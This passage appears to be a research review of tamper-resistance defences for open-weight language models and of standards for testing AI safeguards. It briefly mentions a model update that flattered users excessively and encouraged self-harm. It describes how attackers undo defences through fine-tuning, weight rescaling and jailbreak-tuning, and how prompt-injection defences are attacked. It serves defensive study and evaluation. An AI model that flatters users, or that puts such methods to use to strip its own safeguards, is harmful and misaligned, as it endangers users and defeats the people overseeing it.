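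The attack applies to a broad class of methods. Rosati and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are bounded and the other parts of the network can't magnify changes much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. An informed attacker can therefore restore fast training, but the model grows in proportion to k. In their experiments, the attack recovered the hazardous knowledge within a few steps once they added enough layers, though they had only enough computing power to test one defended layer on Llama.

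Another drawback of SpecDef for open models is that it slows harmless training as much as harmful training. In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed it with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. As the title indicates, this paper controls curvature for particular kinds of data and gives guarantees based on a limited number of examples. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantees of this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions", so they don't cover an attacker who does something else.

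Other recent defences come with weaker claims. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces BECON, which also works through curvature. BECON made a model more resistant to training on harmful examples, but the protection weakened at a high learning rate or after 20 passes through the data. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to block harmful training altogether. It measures how strongly a matrix W responds to each representation h, using the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖, and blocks any input whose ratio is no higher than the largest one found on a set of harmful examples. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate after harmful training was the same as at release. On one of the three datasets, however, the defence also blocked 21% of safe requests to a Qwen model and 31% of those to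 a Llama model. The threshold also stayed fixed during the attacks, but someone who has downloaded the model could change it.

### No information, but recovery in one step

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that the absence of harmful information from a model can't, by itself, guarantee a slow recovery. If the model contains nothing about a subject, the attacker has to teach it from the beginning, however they rearrange the matrices, but that teaching may still be quick.

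They measure information by mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Zero bits is a much stronger condition than linear guardedness, because it means that no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing. Their counterexample is a model with a single weight:

1. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label Y that the developer wants to hide is equal to X.
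2. The model's output is aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the label.
3. The attacker trains the model on examples with the loss ½(aX − Y)². This equals ½(a − 1)², because Y = X and X² = 1.
4. At a = 0 the slope of the loss is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1. The model now gives every label correctly.

A lower bound on recovery time that depends only on mutual information would have to hold for this model too, so the bound couldn't exceed one step when the mutual information is zero bits.

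The same model can satisfy certified unlearning without resisting retraining. Suppose it has other weights for some useful task, and the developer trains only those, on harmless data. The weight a stays at its starting value of 0, so the model is exactly what retraining without the harmful data would produce. It therefore satisfies certified unlearning with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but the attacker still restores the missing ability in one step without affecting the useful task.

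This example is artificial because the input already contains the answer, so the attacker only has to teach the model to copy it. Teaching a model to copy is unlikely to be enough to recover hazardous knowledge about a pathogen. But language models learn a lot of general biology from harmless text, and the proof doesn't establish how much more an attacker would have to teach them.

Rosati and colleagues also tested BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and the results support this concern. A version with random weights couldn't learn two categories of news articles within 1,000 steps. An ordinary pretrained version that hadn't been trained to recognise those categories learned them in about 75 steps, while a version that had learned them and then had them removed took about 252. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model with the categories removed was much better at the other categories,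 but general pretraining clearly made learning faster.

Training order also affects how quickly an attacker can retrain a model. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0 and takes one step toward a secret label, which is 1 or −1, and all its other steps toward 0. Each step covers half the remaining distance. If the step toward the label comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If ten more steps follow, it ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The weight's sign reveals the label in both cases, so the weight contains the same information about it. But an attacker whose steps each cover a tenth of the remaining distance to the label needs 16 steps to get within 0.1 of it in the first case and 22 in the second.

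A broader reason for the failure is that rescaling a model, as SpecDef does, can change how quickly it learns without changing its outputs. Two versions that differ only in this way contain the same information, so a certificate based on information must assign both the same number. That number can't exceed the recovery time of the faster version, and an attacker can convert one version into the other.

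In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues put a small trainable part on top of a frozen language model and set the part so that its output contained no information. With the part's matrices at full scale, an attack reached 70% accuracy in a median of one step. When they scaled one of the matrices down to 2%, the same attack took 306 steps, and at 1.5% it did not reach 70% within the 500-step limit. But multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 makes the 2% version train exactly as the full-scale one does.

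Certifying tamper resistance would require a proof that bounds how much progress any allowed attack can make at each step, including after the attacker rescales the model. Rosati and colleagues explain what such a proof would need but don't provide one.

### Deep Ignorance and its re-test

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, makes the practical case for removing information. It claims that filtering training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. Hazardous material was left out of the training data, so there was nothing to unlearn later. In the relearning comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model resisted relearning longer than models treated with any of the unlearning methods at the two highest learning rates reported for it. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that researchers increasingly see the choice of training data as a key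 way to make models safer, even under tampering. This isn't an independent endorsement, because O'Brien and Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the 2026 paper.

Rosati and colleagues re-tested two of the original models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on strongly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Before the attack, they rescaled the matrices in each attention layer that produce vectors called queries and keys. The model uses only the dot products of queries with keys, so multiplying all the queries by α and dividing all the keys by α doesn't change its output. With α = 8, for instance, a query of 3 and a key of 2 become 24 and 0.25, and their product is still 6. But ordinary training then acts as if the learning rate were 64 times lower for the query matrices and 64 times higher for the key matrices.

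They then trained every weight in the model on 1,172 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Rescaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
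| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model finished about ten percentage points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the filtered model closed that gap (69.3% against 68.9%). When the unfiltered model was rescaled in the other direction, it learned more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous data. A developer could therefore reproduce the apparent benefit of filtering in a few seconds, and an attacker could remove much of it just as quickly.

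Rosati and colleagues go further in places and call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but their figures don't support that. On new questions, which are the better test of what a model knows, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions and three runs, the remaining gap could be due to chance or to a real effect of filtering.

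The comparison also favours the attacker on the filtered model. The same paper's argument implies that a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model. Rosati and colleagues looked for a faster version of the filtered model but compared it with the unfiltered model as released. They didn't report the unfiltered model at α = 8, which might have learned faster too.

The attack lasted only 293 updates, one pass through the questions, and used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The three runs differed only in the order of the questions. Most people who retrain language models use methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, so the same rescaling would affect those methods differently. In a longer attack, which this test didn't cover, the filtered model might catch up completely or might stop improving once it needed facts that the questions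 didn't supply.

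## What evidence a claim that a mitigation works should carry

Rosati and colleagues rescaled a few matrices to make a model trained on hazardous data learn more slowly than one trained without it. Someone who saw only the number of training steps would have misjudged which model was safer. Researchers and government bodies have proposed standards to catch such errors. They mostly agree on how to test a defence but disagree about whether one that only slows attackers down has succeeded.

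### Success plotted against effort

The usual starting point is the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues on testing image classifiers. They ask designers to state a threat model, assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, and try as hard as possible to break their own defence.

The defender may still keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh random noise on every input meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A steering vector in a downloadable model can't count as a secret either.

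An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a claim about a defence. If designers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a different kind of change doesn't refute that claim, though it may be well worth publishing.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of search steps, and checking that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. Suppose an attack succeeds 12% of the time after 100 steps, 21% after 200 and 30% after 400. A designer who stopped at 100 would report 12%, which mostly reflects when the search ended. If the rates were 12%, 13% and 13%, running the attack longer would probably add little. Zloczower and colleagues applied this idea to retraining attacks by measuring each model at 21 points during the attack.

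A curve can also level off because the attack has bad settings. Rosati and colleagues found in their relearning tests that TAR seemed to resist retraining until they raised the learning rate. Testers therefore need to search for good attack settings before they plot the curve.

When a mitigation is tested against several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, because different attacks may break different requests. Suppose three attacks each break 40 requests out of 100. An attacker who uses all three breaks only 40 if the attacks work on the same requests, but could break all 100 if they work on different ones. The number of attacks should appear next to the result.

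They also ask designers to release their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the 2018 image defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Carlini and colleagues put all this advice into a checklist but warn against following it mindlessly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time failed a few.

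### Official guidance

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives developers five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards, including limits on who can use the system and ways to keep the safeguards working.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders either gather some of it or review it.
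4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

This advice is more permissive than the 2019 guidance in some ways. Tests on existing sets of prompts count as one kind of evidence, and companies may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. The two differ less on secrecy than they seem to, because a company can hide a safeguard from the public and still test it against people who know exactly how it works.

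The fourth step is a useful addition because a safeguard that was adequate at release may fail against a new attack. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A developer who finished testing in January would have had good reason to test again.

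Reassessment is much less useful for open models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, then reverted it. It couldn't do this with its open model, gpt-oss-120b, because people have their own copies. Developers of open models therefore need most of their evidence before release.

### What developers of open models disclose

Casper and colleagues looked for this evidence in the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Six of the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported training a model to be harmful before release to see what an attacker could achieve, which it did for gpt-oss. The researchers knew of no other frontier open-weight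 model whose developer had published such a test.

The survey covers what developers wrote, so it may miss tests that some ran but didn't publish. But unpublished tests don't help anyone outside the company judge whether a model is safe to release.

Published research on defences isn't a reliable substitute for outside testing. Casper and colleagues report that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best results from outside testers are only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps if each step uses 32 examples. Even so, the comparison is a good argument for outside testing and for reporting the number of both examples and steps.

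### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters under the same conditions. They used nine attacks, eight of which trained the model further, while the ninth altered its internal vectors. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

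An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this rule, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after one type of training scored only 18% on that test, down from 59%. A harmfulness score overstates the danger of a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. On 14 of the 21 models, that attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to corrupt as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

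Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' designers. They used ReFAT, rerouting, latent adversarial training, TAR, and CRL, which extends rerouting. The undefended model reached 0.88 under its worst attack, and CRL reached 0.87. TAR did best at 0.76, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

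The 90% rule doesn't penalise TAR for this damage, because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. A ranking by harmfulness alone would therefore put TAR first even though it had badly damaged the model. Anyone comparing defences also needs to know how much each one reduces the model's ordinary ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. The next table summarises the results, using average harmfulness across the malicious attacks.

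| Defence | Harmfulness after attack | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Almost no protection |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | At least 0.70 | MMLU-Pro fell to between 7% and 9% on the Llama models |

The comparison was a little unfair to the defences at first, because the attacker could try 40 settings while each defence used its designers' defaults. Hossain and colleagues then tuned Booster and a version of TAR, but a full-strength attack still reached at least 0.82 in every case.

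TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so these results don't show how well RMU or data filtering removes knowledge.

### CounterSteer's reporting

CounterSteer, the steering defence against planted instructions, is a good example of how to report a test, whether or not it would withstand a determined outside attacker. Russinovich set the main pass marks in advance and ran each final test once, on examples kept out of development. This mattered because one alternative configuration beat the chosen one in every development comparison but did worse in its single final test.

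Russinovich published the plans with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. But no outside party recorded when the plans were written, so readers have to trust that they came first.

He also checked that the defended agent still did its job, since an agent that never acts can't be hijacked. If the undefended agent sometimes failed to act when nobody was attacking it, he required the defended agent to fail no more often. In the final tests, the defended agent's failure rate was at most 0.75 times the undefended agent's. He had set no limit in advance for cases where the undefended rate was zero, so he reported the defended rate, which was at most 5.8%, and read the flagged cases individually. In the same study, one rival filter stopped all 180 attacks on GLM-4.5-Air but reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 42%.

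Failed attacks also need careful interpretation. Russinovich tried two gradient attacks on CounterSteer's known weakness, in which planted text changes a detail of an action the user wanted. Neither did better than plain planted instructions. Because a simple search over wordings had already beaten the defence in most cases, he attributed the failure to how the gradient attacks were built and didn't count them as two more attacks defeated.

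Another attack tried to make the model repeat the planted instruction in its own words and obey it later. It failed in all 18 cases, but it also failed without the defence, so the paper calls the question "open rather than answered". A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the same attack works on something else. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on defences already known to be broken.

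Russinovich disclosed flaws in the test. In one set of 52 test examples, 12 differed from a development template only by letter case or one whitespace character. He kept them in the results because removing them after seeing the scores would have changed the test.

### What 52 attempts can show

Even a well-run test can leave a lot of uncertainty if it is small. Russinovich reports 95% Wilson intervals, which contain every success rate p for which the observed share of successes is within 1.96 standard errors of p. If an attack never succeeds in n attempts, this means

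p² ≤ 1.96² · p(1 − p)/n

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

With 52 attempts, the limit is 3.84/55.84, or about 6.9%. The next table gives more examples.

| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0% to 17.6% |
| 0 | 52 | 0% to 6.9% |
| 2 | 52 | 1.1% to 13.0% |
| 0 | 381 | 0% to 1.0% |
| 0 | 3,838 | 0% to 0.1% |

A result of 0 in 52 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of 5%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. It also isn't clearly better than 2 in 52, because if two successes fell at random among 104 attempts split into two groups of 52, both would land in the same group about half the time.

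These intervals apply only to the attack that the testers used. A tester can treat the 52 requests as a random sample of similar requests, but the tester chose the attack, and a real attacker can choose a different one. In *Revisiting JBShield*, the first attack rarely succeeded, but the final one worked nearly half the time against the same defence. Repeating the first attack more times would have measured its success rate more precisely without revealing that a different attack could do much better.

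The same problem can arise within a single test. Planted text meant to change a detail of Gemma's actions succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, both with the same wording. If the test had used four wordings 13 times each, that wording would have worked in 2 of 13 cases, or 15%, and an attacker who noticed this would use only that one. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 4% to 42%.

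### What a certificate should state

A certificate can prove that even the best attack in a defined set will fail, which no number of failed attacks can do. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to tests where both are possible, but they point out that proofs about image classifiers usually cover a particular list of images, not new ones. If a developer certifies 92% of a set of test prompts, that figure is still only an estimate of the share for future prompts. It should be reported with an uncertainty interval, and it applies only if future prompts resemble the tested ones.

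Proofs should meet similar demands to tests. Anyone offering a certificate should state which attacks it covers, what outcome it guarantees, what it assumes and what trade-offs it involves. They should also say whether it covers the attacks people actually use. The next table shows how well two of the prompt defences meet these demands.

| What to state | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
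| Attacks covered | Up to 20 tokens added to the end of a harmful prompt | Added strings that fail once enough of their characters change |
| Guaranteed outcome | The defence rejects the prompt | The defence stops the attack with a calculated probability |
| Main assumption | The filter flags the harmful prompt on its own | The attacker's string is fragile |
| Cost | 21 filter calls, and 3% of safe prompts rejected | Usually up to 20 model calls, and lower scores on ordinary tasks |
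| Realistic attacks outside the set | Rewording, role-play and persuasion over several turns | The same, plus sturdier strings |

As the third row shows, a defender can measure how well its own filter works, but an attacker has an incentive to make SmoothLLM's assumption false. Assumptions like this shrink the set of attacks a certificate covers, so they belong next to the claim, not in an appendix.

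Designers should also run strong attacks inside the certified set. If one succeeds more often than the guarantee allows, the proof or the code has a mistake. The impossible radius reported for Certified Semantic Smoothing shows that such mistakes happen, although an attack might not have found that one.

Rando and colleagues suggest that papers say whether they aim to improve real-world security or scientific understanding. This would help with certificates, because a proof that covers one changed word could be valuable to researchers while giving a company almost no protection.

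### Measuring what an attack costs

One objection to these standards is that almost no defence for language models would meet them if success meant stopping every informed attacker. Developers might then abandon defences that would have stopped many people. Rando and colleagues report a related view, that complex systems that reduce risk without eliminating it may be secure enough. Athalye and colleagues, however, consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to a few thousand search steps.

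The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) offers an alternative to a simple pass or fail. In its example, a developer pays testers to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious person would need to get past them. The developer then uses this estimate to model how many people would give up, how many would succeed and how much harm they could do. If the estimated risk exceeds a limit set in advance, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how the system is offered.

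Suppose 100 people want a dangerous answer. Sixty would give up after an hour, thirty after ten hours and ten after a hundred. A safeguard that takes two hours to beat stops 60 of them, and so does one that takes nine hours. One that takes twenty hours stops 90. Making a safeguard slower to beat helps only if the added time makes more attackers give up. This is consistent with Athalye and colleagues' point, since raising the time needed from one second to ten would stop nobody.

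The institute already measures effort in its own tests. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the institute's December 2025 trends report found that universal jailbreaks, which once took its testers minutes to find, were taking longer. The testers still got past every system in some way, so a pass-or-fail test would have missed the improvement.

A cost estimate based on the cheapest attack testers find is only an upper limit, because someone may find a cheaper one. In the institute's example, developers can test safeguards separately and combine the results, whereas Carlini and colleagues want attacks on the complete system. Adding up separate costs could overstate the total if one trick gets past several safeguards.

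Sharing is a bigger problem. If the first successful attacker posts the method online, the other 99 people may need only a few minutes to repeat it. This is especially serious for open models, because one person can retrain a model and upload the result. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of open text models already exist with their safeguards deliberately disabled. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much effort the first successful attack takes and how much effort it takes to repeat.

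A claim that a defence deters attackers should give the time, money and skill an attack requires, as well as the number of training steps. Step counts are useful for comparing defences, but Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack needing thousands of steps might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could cost more, though they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

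A designer can honestly claim that a partial defence works against a weaker attacker if the claim specifies that attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested one who could train for at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. After tuning, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack, although it failed under the full-strength one. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so Booster might be useful there, but this result would not justify releasing the model's weights.
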